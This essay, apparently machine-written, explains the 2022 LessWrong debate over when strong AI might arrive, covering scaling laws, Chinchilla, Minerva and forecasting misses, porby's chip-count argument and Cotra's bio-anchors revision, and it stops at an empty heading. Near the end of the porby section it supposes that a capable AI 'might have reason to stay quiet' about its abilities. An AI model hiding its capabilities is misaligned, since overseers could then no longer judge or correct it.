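# The 2022 LessWrong arguments that strong AI was near, and the replies

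## What was known about AI progress in 2022

In 2022, several writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI, argued that AI powerful enough to remake or endanger human society might arrive within about a decade. They cited chip sales, measured patterns in how language models improve, and new model results that had surprised even professional forecasters. Others thought the case was badly overconfident, and a few offered to bet money against it. When asked, machine-learning researchers generally expected such AI to take several decades.

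### Timelines and median dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, usually expressed as probabilities by year, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100. People quote the median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of arrival, which is 2045 in this example.

Two forecasters can share a median date for the arrival of strong AI and still disagree about how likely it is to arrive soon. Suppose both have a median of 2045. One gives a 5% chance of arrival before 2030, because they think they know of an obstacle that will take at least a decade to clear. The other gives 30%, because they doubt that any such obstacle exists. This difference matters to a government or a student choosing a career, because those are the years in which they would have to act. Medians are also hard to compare when they are for different targets.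 AI that does every job more cheaply than a person is a harder target than AI that could do great damage if misused, and one person could put the two twenty years apart without contradiction.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Most of the 2022 argument concerned large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training, counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb links the three:

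training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain the six in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, their paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. The count leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, because it typically uses less than 10% of the total.

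GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs. Chinchilla, which DeepMind presented in March 2022, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. Chinchilla therefore used a little under twice as much compute as GPT-3, with two-fifths of the parameters and nearly five times the text. Forecasters like to use training compute because money buys it, so they can project it from their estimates of chip prices and budgets, which they can't do for research insight.

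### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla result

A projection of compute is only useful if compute buys something predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first strong evidence that it does. They trained many language models of different sizes, on different amounts of data, and found that prediction error (the "loss") fell along smooth power laws. A formula of this kind, linking a model's error to its size, data and compute, is a scaling law. Their law for size, where data is plentiful, is

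L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Ten times the compute, well spent, cuts it by about 11%. These are small gains for a lot of money, but the curves showed no bend over a more than million-fold range. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that they must flatten somewhere before zero. Nor does the formula tell anyone which abilities come with a given loss, and a forecaster has to supply that link from somewhere else.

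The 2020 work also recommended how to divide compute between model size and training data. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73 and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters) and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on roughly 300 billion tokens each, despite their different sizes.

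Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found the advice wrong. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split between size and data in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. They fixed the compute, varied the size and looked for the bottom of the valley. And they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

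L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and the other two terms are the error added by having a finite network and finite data. The three methods estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in 2020. Model size and data should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute increases tenfold.

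The gap came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues measured losses. During training, developers shrink each adjustment to the model on a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues took losses from partway through runs whose schedule suited a longer run, which made training on less data look worse than it was and skewed the fit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a systematic bias towards larger models trained for fewer steps.

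Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, while Gopher averaged 60.0%. They compared only one pair of large runs because more would have cost too much, but Chinchilla also scored higher on nearly everything else they tried.

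| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | about 770 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

*Published compute figures, rounded. PaLM's token count is worked back from its compute with the rule of thumb.*

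The Chinchilla result gave reasons for both shorter and longer timelines. It was a large improvement that needed no new hardware, and it meant that everybody extrapolating from GPT-3 had been relying on a badly trained model. But it also made text the scarce input. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion, far more than any dataset then in use.

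In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in mid-2022, the essayist Gwern concluded that parameter counts would stop growing and that developers would instead train models of existing size properly, on more data. Developers did move to more data, and they went beyond twenty tokens per parameter, the ratio that is best only for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers have since trained small models well past that ratio on purpose, because small models are cheaper to run.

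### The model results of 2022

PaLM, Google's language model of April 2022, used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, according to the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). It was trained on about 1.4 tokens per parameter, in line with the pre-Chinchilla advice to favor larger models over more data. The largest language model in the paper's table could therefore have improved substantially with more training data and no additional parameters, which is one reason readers took the Chinchilla paper so seriously.

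The same month, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from captions. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built it on CLIP, a network that represents images and captions as points in the same numerical space. One network turns the caption into a point that a matching image might occupy. A second produces a small image from that point by starting with noise and removing it step by step, and two more enlarge the image to 1,024 pixels square. The samples, which Ramesh and colleagues selected, included a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. In their own comparison, the images were about as good as those from GLIDE, OpenAI's earlier system, but more varied. The pictures probably influenced opinion more than this modest measured improvement did.

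In May, DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gato, a single network that used the same weights for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers converted words, image patches, button presses and robot movements into tokens and trained Gato to predict the next token, much as language models are trained on text. Gato scored above half the expert level on more than 450 of the tasks. The researchers kept it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time.

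How much Gato's results bear on general intelligence is debatable. Gato learned its control tasks largely by imitating recordings of specialist programs, which still beat it on Atari games. Reed and colleagues presented it as a test of whether one agent could have many skills, and hoped that scaling it up would overcome its remaining limits. Gwern expected a larger successor but made no promises about how well it would generalise. In a later note on *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote that this line of work ended when the success of ChatGPT led Google to merge its AI laboratories and assign them to build a rival language model, and that similar approaches reappeared only much later.

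Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, came out on 30 June 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) tested it on MATH, a benchmark of 12,000 school-level contest problems. They showed it four worked examples and let it write out its reasoning. With one attempt per problem, it got 33.6% right, compared with 8.8% for plain PaLM and 6.9% for the best result published before that. Taking the most common final answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 50.3%, since correct attempts tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do. Only the final answers were marked, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning counted in full.

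### The forecast that missed

Minerva mattered so much to the timelines debate because people had already forecast scores on MATH. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, opened a prize contest on the platform Hypermind, asking forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks every June from 2022 to 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the actual best score was 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Their MATH forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and Minerva came within two points of it three years early.

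Steinhardt found that both results lay in the far tail of the forecasts, so the forecasters had not only made wrong central guesses but also given very little probability to scores this high. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without this limit the MMLU forecast might have allowed for the actual result, but that Minerva's MATH score would very likely still have been above their 95th percentile. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who had no such limit. Minerva's 50.3% on MATH was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for *2026*.

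Lucky timing also played a part, because Minerva appeared on the day the question closed. But Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's latest public model, davinci-002, on MATH, and it scored 19.1%. A model that anyone could use could therefore already score well above the forecast before Minerva existed.

One commenter on Steinhardt's post read less into the error, arguing that scores often jump suddenly on a new benchmark that few people have tried, and that a good forecaster would have allowed for this. The commenter's example was an earlier reading test, on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The argument seems right, and it explains why the forecast should have been wider. It doesn't explain the direction of the error, which varied between benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted on video recognition and somewhat slower on resisting deliberately misleading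 images.

Forecasts also became more accurate. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, which Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found was well within both the crowd platform Metaculus's forecast and Steinhardt's own public forecast. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts look about right on most benchmarks, but were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. The 2022 miss is strong evidence that informed people were underrating language models at the time, but weaker evidence that forecasts always underestimate AI progress.

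### What researchers expected

In 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, surveyed about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. It asked them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported a median date of 2059, assuming no major disruption to science, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, noted that the expected wait had shrunk by eight years over the six years between surveys, so the date had barely moved.

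The 2059 estimate is less firm than it looks. AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year at which the average crossed 50%, so 2059 is not a typical respondent's answer. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2016 the researchers had also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, and Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the median answer was 2138 instead of 2061.

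Alexander also graded the 2022 respondents on 32 narrower milestones and found that nine had come sooner than expected and none later. He could not have found any late ones, because he was writing in 2023 and every median date in the survey was 2024 or after. The errors on the nine early milestones are harder to excuse. Respondents expected AI to play winning tournament poker in 2027, though a program had beaten champions in 2019, and they put five milestones that ChatGPT met within months at four to ten years away. For a few hard milestones, they gave much earlier dates than the 2016 respondents had. They expected AI to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2037, for example, rather than 2066. No system had met the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence by December 2026, so the 2059 date is still untested.

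One survey answer does not fit well with such a distant date. AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made if hardware costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, and the median answer was 60%. For halving the number of researchers over a decade, it was only 25%. Respondents thus already attributed much of AI's progress to cheaper computing, the trend that people with short timelines proposed to extrapolate.

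Some writers that year disagreed with the survey, while others defended views close to it. In September the pseudonymous LessWrong writer porby argued for a median date of about 2030 for AGI, meaning AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if misused or misaligned. In August Ajeya Cotra, whose "bio anchors" method estimates the compute required by comparison with the brain and evolution, had moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. After an April post meant to sound a "fire alarm" over short timelines, sceptics replied with objections and a bet.

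## porby's argument that strong AI would come around 2030

On 28 September 2022, porby posted *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* on LessWrong, giving a median date of about 2030 for AGI. The essay was an entry for the AI Worldview Prize, a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered money for essays that would change its estimates about AI. By porby's definition, AGI only has to be able to threaten humanity's future if misused or misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). This is a less demanding standard than the one in the AI Impacts survey, so porby and the surveyed researchers disagree somewhat less than their dates of 2030 and 2059 suggest.

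porby thought that researchers had already captured a large part of intelligence with very little effort, and that enough chips were on the way to capture much more. They also thought that most people with long timelines had never worked out what their own surprise at recent progress implied.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Nearly all the large language models of 2022 were transformers, a type of network that Google introduced in 2017. A transformer writes one token at a time, and chooses each token by running the text so far once through a fixed stack of layers. Because the text also has a maximum length, the amount of work one pass can do is limited. Long division takes more steps as the numbers get longer. porby pointed out that for any given transformer there must therefore be a division too long for it to do in one pass, however much anyone retrains it. One commenter objected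 that a transformer's work grows with the length of its input. That is true, but the maximum input length still limits the work.

Despite this limit, GPT-3 could write working code and, with a little help, stories that stayed consistent. In one exchange it wrote the lines of a character who could not balance parentheses, and then those of a human correcting the mistake. Gato handled its 604 tasks with about 0.2% as many parameters as the largest PaLM model. porby concluded that much of what people call intelligence must be algorithmically simple, or it would not fit into such a restricted machine. porby had not expected this in 2016, and thought few others had.

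Another commenter replied that people can't divide large integers in one step either, and that no finite system could do so for integers of every size. This is a good reply about division, since a limit shared by every possible mind isn't evidence about transformers in particular. porby's argument then has to rest on how much the models do despite the limit, which the one-pass framing overstates. GPT-3 makes a separate pass for every token of a program and rereads what it has already written, so its own output serves as a kind of working memory. GPT-3 therefore showed that each small step of writing an essay or a program is easy once the previous steps are on the page, which is a weaker claim than porby's but still surprising.

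porby knew that many passes can do more than one. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" to a question was already known to improve a model's answers, and porby explained why: the more gradually a text proceeds, the less the model has to compute at each token. They then hinted at models that would build this in and so escape the one-pass limit, but withheld the details because they were "genuinely concerned" about where the work might lead. They wrote only that it was already happening, and that AGI might need no other breakthrough.

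Two years later OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" trained by trial and reward to write out its working at length before answering, and other developers soon followed. This is probably close to what porby had in mind, though they never published the withheld details. The match is imperfect because porby asked what would happen if developers embraced step-by-step work "architecturally", while reasoning models mostly repeat the same limited pass many more times. But porby was right on the broader point that giving models more steps would greatly extend what they can do.

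### Why porby did not expect progress to stall

porby thought the transformer was unlikely to be the only design that worked this well. If it were, progress could stop once researchers had exhausted it. A rival design without attention apparently matched transformers of similar size. porby thought transformers became dominant because they came early and were easy to train on many chips at once, after which the field had little reason to look elsewhere. One academic commenter was sceptical, arguing that big companies must have had teams looking for alternatives since 2017 and would have found any easy improvement. porby replied that they had chosen a transformer for their own research because a new design would have been a lot of work and harder for other people to use. That reply explains why better designs might go unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

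porby also argued from how machine-learning researchers make discoveries. Many advances began as hunches, with the explanation following years later if at all, and talented newcomers could contribute after a few months. porby compared the field to someone lying face down under an apple tree, reaching backward blindly and still finding plenty of fruit. They read the Chinchilla result in the same way, as a large gain that had been there for the taking.

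porby also argued from the human brain that much better learning methods must be possible, since people learn to reason better than GPT-3 without reading trillions of words. The brain itself is unlikely to be the best possible design, porby argued, because humans were merely the first species on Earth to reach this level of intelligence. As an example, porby suggested imagining one's own mind with a calculator's ability to multiply. Nothing else would have to get worse. Evolution would struggle to make this change, but a programmer can easily connect a calculator to an AI.

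### The consistency test

porby's own expectations had already changed a great deal. They would once have guessed that computers would beat professional Go players somewhere between 2030 and 2080, and that something like GPT-3 would arrive in 2060 or 2070. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat top Go players in 2016, porby moved their median date for AGI to about 2050. After GPT-3 they thought that one more comparable advance would cut the wait to about ten years. GPT-4 was not out by September 2022, but the year's other results had persuaded them.

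porby turned this history into a test for everyone else. Take somebody who in 2022 has a median date of 2080. If recent progress surprised them, it should have brought their date forward, so their earlier date must have been much later than 2080, and they should ask whether they ever believed that. If progress did not surprise them, they have a good model of the field and ought to be able to predict the next few years. porby had never heard of a person of this second sort with long timelines and very much wanted to meet one. They suspected that most people had never tracked their probabilities at all and had settled on a date that didn't sound too crazy.

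The test seems to count against the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Their median date moved by only two years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although GPT-3, PaLM and Minerva all came out in between. The two surveys reached different people, but such a small shift is hard to explain if those systems surprised the field as a whole.

Someone could pass the test and still expect AGI to come late in two ways, and porby gave neither much attention. One is to have been very uncertain all along. A commenter who had thought about the question for about eight years expected AGI to need anywhere from zero to about twenty further key insights, and said progress had not surprised them much because their range was so wide. The other is to change one's mind about what a result means. porby had assumed that GPT-3's abilities would require something close to general intelligence, and when GPT-3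 appeared, they kept most of that assumption and moved their AGI date closer. Someone else could reasonably drop the assumption, decide that fluent text was easier than it had looked, and barely change their AGI date. People did much the same with chess, which they once thought required real intelligence.

A commenter who works on AGI said the GPT models had not substantially surprised them. They believed the major remaining hurdle was the switch from fast, intuitive thinking to slow, deliberate thinking. Reasoning models have since made considerable progress on this, so the commenter had a sound idea of what was missing, but the hurdle did not take as long to address as a late date for strong AI would require.

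porby's test is most useful against false modesty. Someone might express ignorance by spreading the probability of AGI evenly from now until the end of time, but this gives almost no chance of it in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim.

### Counting chips in GPT3 units

The hardware argument began with Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $0.151 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2016, $0.655 billion in the same quarter of 2019, and $3.806 billion in the same quarter of 2022, a 25-fold rise in six years. Sales of its gaming chips rose only about 5.3-fold from their lowest to highest point over the period, even with demand from cryptocurrency miners.

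porby accepted that a boom in chip sales doesn't prove that AGI is near, since buyers might be filling a new market and then stop. But such a boom is more likely if existing methods lead to AGI soon, because companies can then profit without waiting for a fundamental breakthrough. The reasoning is sound but the evidence is modest, because sales would also boom in a world where AI was merely very profitable.

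To show what the money bought, porby invented a unit. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs, and one Nvidia A100, the leading AI chip of the time, could perform up to 1.56 × 10^14 FLOPs a second at the precision porby chose:

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ 1.56 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^9 seconds, or about 761 months

A thousand A100s could therefore do the job in roughly a month, allowing for some wasted time. porby called this amount of hardware one GPT3. At $12,500 per A100, Nvidia's revenue for the July 2022 quarter gives

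$3.806 billion ÷ $12,500 ≈ 304,000 chips

Over about 91 days, this comes to some 3,300 chips, or 3.3 GPT3 units, a day. A thousand units would be a million chips, which would cost about $12.5 billion and take Nvidia about ten months to produce. Google's revenue was around $70 billion in a single quarter of 2022, so a hyperscaler (a company that runs very large data centres) could have afforded it.

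porby acknowledged that the calculation is rough. It counts all of Nvidia's data-centre revenue as A100 sales, though the company also sold other chips and networking equipment, and it leaves out the cost of buildings and electricity. Correcting for these might change the answer by about a factor of two, which would not much affect the conclusion that companies in 2022 could buy a thousand times the hardware needed for GPT-3, far more than anyone had yet used to train a model.

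New chips would add to this. Nvidia reported that the H100, due to reach customers that October, trained a model like GPT-3 about four times as fast as the A100, with only about 1.5 times as many transistors. Much of the gain came from designing the chip specifically for AI.

### The dispute about physical limits

porby also estimated how long chips could keep improving. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the Landauer limit, which is

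E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. porby compared it with the energy that a whole AI chip uses and found a gap of roughly a million times, which suggested that chips had a great deal of room to improve.

Jacob Cannell, who writes on LessWrong about brains and computing hardware, replied under porby's post that this analysis was naive because most of the energy in a modern chip goes on moving bits along wires, which the Landauer limit for a single logic operation doesn't include. Chips are therefore far closer to their practical minimum energy use than "a million times" suggests. Cannell also thought the industry had good reason to believe that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was ending. porby answered that they had left out a lot about hardware limits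 because it would not change the conclusion. In a footnote, they had already estimated that the switching energy of transistors was only about a thousand times the Landauer limit, and they expected much of the remaining gain to come from better chip design.

The two gave similar probabilities, 65% and 70%, for a 100-fold gain in machine learning efficiency within 20 years. But Cannell took efficiency to mean training performance per dollar, while porby's original estimate concerned energy, so the similar odds don't settle their dispute about physics. They do show that neither expected physical limits to stop progress soon. porby's argument hardly depends on the figure of a million, because porby thought AGI might need no further doublings.

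Cannell's view of physical limits did not lead to long timelines either. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argued that if the brain is already near the practical limits of efficiency, AI that matched it would have little room left for a sudden leap beyond human ability. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a later reply, disputes the energy analysis behind this argument, so the limits themselves are contested.

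In 2022 Cannell made a separate case for short timelines, giving about a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. Cannell ranked animal brains and AI systems by how much computing each does while learning, and found that the ranking roughly matched their abilities. Cannell estimated that a human brain performs about 10^25 operations over its years of learning, some 17 times Chinchilla's training compute, and expected AI to match human intelligence between 2026 and 2032. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOPs in 2023, but it did not match human ability in every area. This is evidence against treating Cannell's model as a simple compute threshold for AGI, though Cannell had said that AGI might also need new algorithms.

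### How the hardware forecasts turned out

porby sketched a scenario for the three years to 2025. If Nvidia's production rose another fivefold and each chip became four times as fast, its output of computing power would be 20 times that of 2022, or about 67 GPT3 units a day. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $41.1 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2025, which is 10.8 times the 2022 figure. Revenue reflects prices as well as the number of chips, and newer chips cost more. If they sold for two to three times as much as an A100, Nvidia was shipping around four to five times as many chips, each considerably more than four times as fast for the newest models. The scenario was therefore about right, and perhaps too cautious on total computing power.

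porby had also named a sign that would count against them: a sustained slowing or fall in demand for AI chips across all manufacturers. It had not appeared by the quarter that ended in January 2026, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $62.3 billion.

porby's longer forecast was that each hyperscaler would have between 10,000 and 200,000 GPT3 units by September 2027. By peak speed an H100 is worth about 3.2 A100s, so the range is equivalent to about 3 million to 63 million H100s per company. Epoch AI estimated in October 2024 that Google might have the equivalent of over a million H100s, or about 3,200 GPT3 units, and Microsoft about half as many. At the start of 2026 it put all the AI chips in the world at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, or about 48,000 units. The largest owners will very likely reach the bottom of porby's range in time, if they have not already. The top looks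 much too high, since a single company would need about four times as much hardware as the whole world had at the start of 2026.

### porby's later reviews

In May 2023 porby revised the essay for a similar contest run by Open Philanthropy, another grant-maker. The new version dealt only with timelines and added a large section, which porby redacted. Because readers can't evaluate the redacted section, it shouldn't make them more confident in porby's date.

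In a December 2023 review, porby left their dates unchanged. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had more than tripled in two quarters, from $4.28 billion to $14.51 billion, and porby now thought a fivefold rise in three years looked conservative. They lowered their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to about 30%. Their risk estimate had always depended on when AGI would arrive. In 2022 they thought humanity would probably be fine if AGI took a hundred years, but not if existing designs somehow scaled up to AGI overnight.

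In December 2026, porby's median date was still more than three years away. It may not be obvious whether the prediction has come true, though one commenter, who saved a copy of the essay in 2022 so that people could hold porby to it, expected that it would be. porby defined AGI by the harm it was capable of doing, so it could exist for some time before anyone agreed that it had arrived. porby had considered this, suggesting that the first sign might be a proof of concept whose implications only specialists would recognise, or that a capable system might have reason to stay quiet.

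## Ajeya Cotra's revised forecast, a median of 2040

porby thought that estimates based on the brain could only put bounds on what AI would need. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had built a whole forecast on them. She published her method, bio anchors, in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*, with a median date of about 2050. In August 2022, about two months before porby's essay, she explained on LessWrong why she had moved it to 2040.

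Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined it as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. This definition concerns only AI's effects, but she usually pictured one large model, or a group of similar ones, automating enough work to cause the acceleration.

### How bio anchors produces a date

Cotra began by estimating how much training compute transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she made several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. The main ones start from the human brain, which Cotra puts at around 10^15 FLOPs a second. She assumed that a transformative model would be of roughly comparable size, and used a scaling law to work out how many examples it would have to learn from. Then

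training compute ≈ compute per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example, or "effective horizon length", are how long a model must work before its trainers can tell how well it did. Predicting the next word takes about a second of thinking. Learning a complicated new skill might require examples that last for hours, and training would then take thousands of times more computation. Cotra therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. Two other anchors used the computation done by one brain over a human lifetime and by every nervous system in evolutionary history. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them.

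Next came algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the requirement about every two and a half years. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford. By her estimate a dollar bought 10^17 FLOPs in 2020, and this would double about every two and a half years, while budgets for the largest training runs also grew. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the falling requirement meets the rising supply. At constant rates, this takes

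years ≈ log(compute needed ÷ compute affordable) ÷ log(yearly growth)

where yearly growth combines better methods, cheaper compute and bigger budgets.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the gap in 2020 at about twelve factors of ten and Cotra's assumed growth at 3.6-fold, or 0.556 factors of ten, a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 12 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 22 years, until about 2042. Cotra's median was later because she expected budgets to grow more slowly once they were large. Her median was also only for when somebody could afford the training, and building the system could take longer.

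### The numbers of 2020 and 2022

| Transformative AI by | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | not given | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | not given | 50% |
| 2050 | about 50% | 60% |

Most of the change is in the early years. The chance of arrival by 2036 more than doubled, while the chance by 2050 rose by only about ten points. Cotra also put the chance of arrival by 2026 at about 10%. It had not arrived by December of that year, which was the likely outcome under that forecast.

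Cotra checked how strong her reasons would have to be to justify the new figure for 2036. She converted both probabilities to odds and divided:

(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

So everything she had learned or worked out since 2020 had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't. porby wanted other forecasters to do this kind of accounting. A factor of three is not large, and a few modest pieces of evidence could produce it.

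Cotra suspected that she might change her forecast too little, because a big change would make her 2020 forecast look unreasonable. She also suspected that she might shorten it too much, because most of her friends already had short timelines, and in two years she had often heard that hers were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten later found it a little suspicious that her reasons, which came more from discussion than from events, shifted her forecast in the same direction as the mood around her. The commenter added that she had changed her forecast before ChatGPT's release, when the mood shifted most.

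### Why Cotra moved her date

The most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, provided this made AI progress many times faster, because the resulting systems could soon automate everything else. For example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers working ten times as fast would need about one.

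AI research may also be one of the easier fields to automate. A model can learn from huge amounts of code, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. Machine learning has a well-defined set of things to try, such as small changes to a network's design or training method.

Cotra had expected a transformative model to need the human ability to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly, and had thought that teaching this ability would require training examples that were each hours long. She saw little evidence by 2022 that such training had come to need less compute. But a model that only had to speed up AI research might not need the ability, since it could stay close to what it had practised. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to around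 the size of the brain. Each of its training examples takes about one second of thinking, compared with an average of about 32 seconds for the shortest horizon in the 2020 report, so the compute needed falls about 32-fold.

The 2020 report had simply extended past trends in hardware and algorithms. Cotra now thought these trends depended on investment. If AI products made money, companies would spend more on research, which would speed up progress. AI that did part of the research would speed it up further. Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to research into the model in 2023, and according to Alexander, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

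Cotra also corrected a mistake about prices. She had based her 2020 estimate on the V100, an Nvidia chip that was already being replaced, and its successor did about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. Large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to keep their chips about 1.5 times as busy. Compute had therefore been nearly ten times cheaper than she thought (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4). At the rate she had assumed, prices would take about eight years to fall that much. But all three trends together run at 3.6-fold a year, so the correction brings the crossing forward by less than two years.

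Two other reasons affected Cotra's forecast less. Scaling had not stalled, but she had already thought it 80% likely that scaled-up versions of 2020 methods would work, so two more years of progress made her only a little more confident. Progress on some benchmarks, such as Minerva's score on MATH, had also beaten the forecasts, but she had not been following particular abilities closely and was unsure how much this should change her view.

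### Reasons for later dates, and claims she rejected

Cotra was surprised that companies had not done more to commercialise language models. She had expected assistants that wrote emails or did simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. She thought that either the models were less impressive than they seemed or making useful products from them was harder than expected. This reason no longer held after ChatGPT appeared that November. By December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of about $30.5 billion, according to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, compared with the $17 billion she had predicted.

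Her other reason for a later date was the Chinchilla result. Her 2020 report assumed that the training data needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow in direct proportion. For a model 1,000 times larger, that means 1,000 times as much data instead of about 250 times. Because Cotra based the model's size on the brain, the extra data made the model more expensive to train.

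Several commenters thought this was backwards. They argued that developers could still train models the old way, so discovering a better way could only bring AI closer. Cotra answered that the effect depends on the forecasting method. Someone who judges by how impressive GPT-3 was should shorten their timeline, since GPT-3 turned out to be weaker than it needed to be for its compute, but someone who fixes the model's size in advance should lengthen it. Her answer is consistent, but the commenters' argument seems stronger, because the fixed size looks like a weak assumption. A brain can't easily double its data, because that would mean living twice as long, so evolution may have made brains larger than a network with plenty of text would need to be.

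She still rejected several claims that often went with short timelines. She did not expect researchers to stumble on a deep core of intelligence that would suddenly make AI far more general. She expected transformative AI to look much like existing systems, perhaps combined with known techniques such as search. She gave only about a 15% chance that training it would cost less than $10 billion, and a similar chance that a company worth less than 2% as much as the largest technology firms would train it. She also did not think that the first very profitable AI product would mark a point of no return. She thought changing course would get steadily harder, but that people could still take drastic steps late on, such as shutting down data centres.

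### Objections to the 2022 forecast

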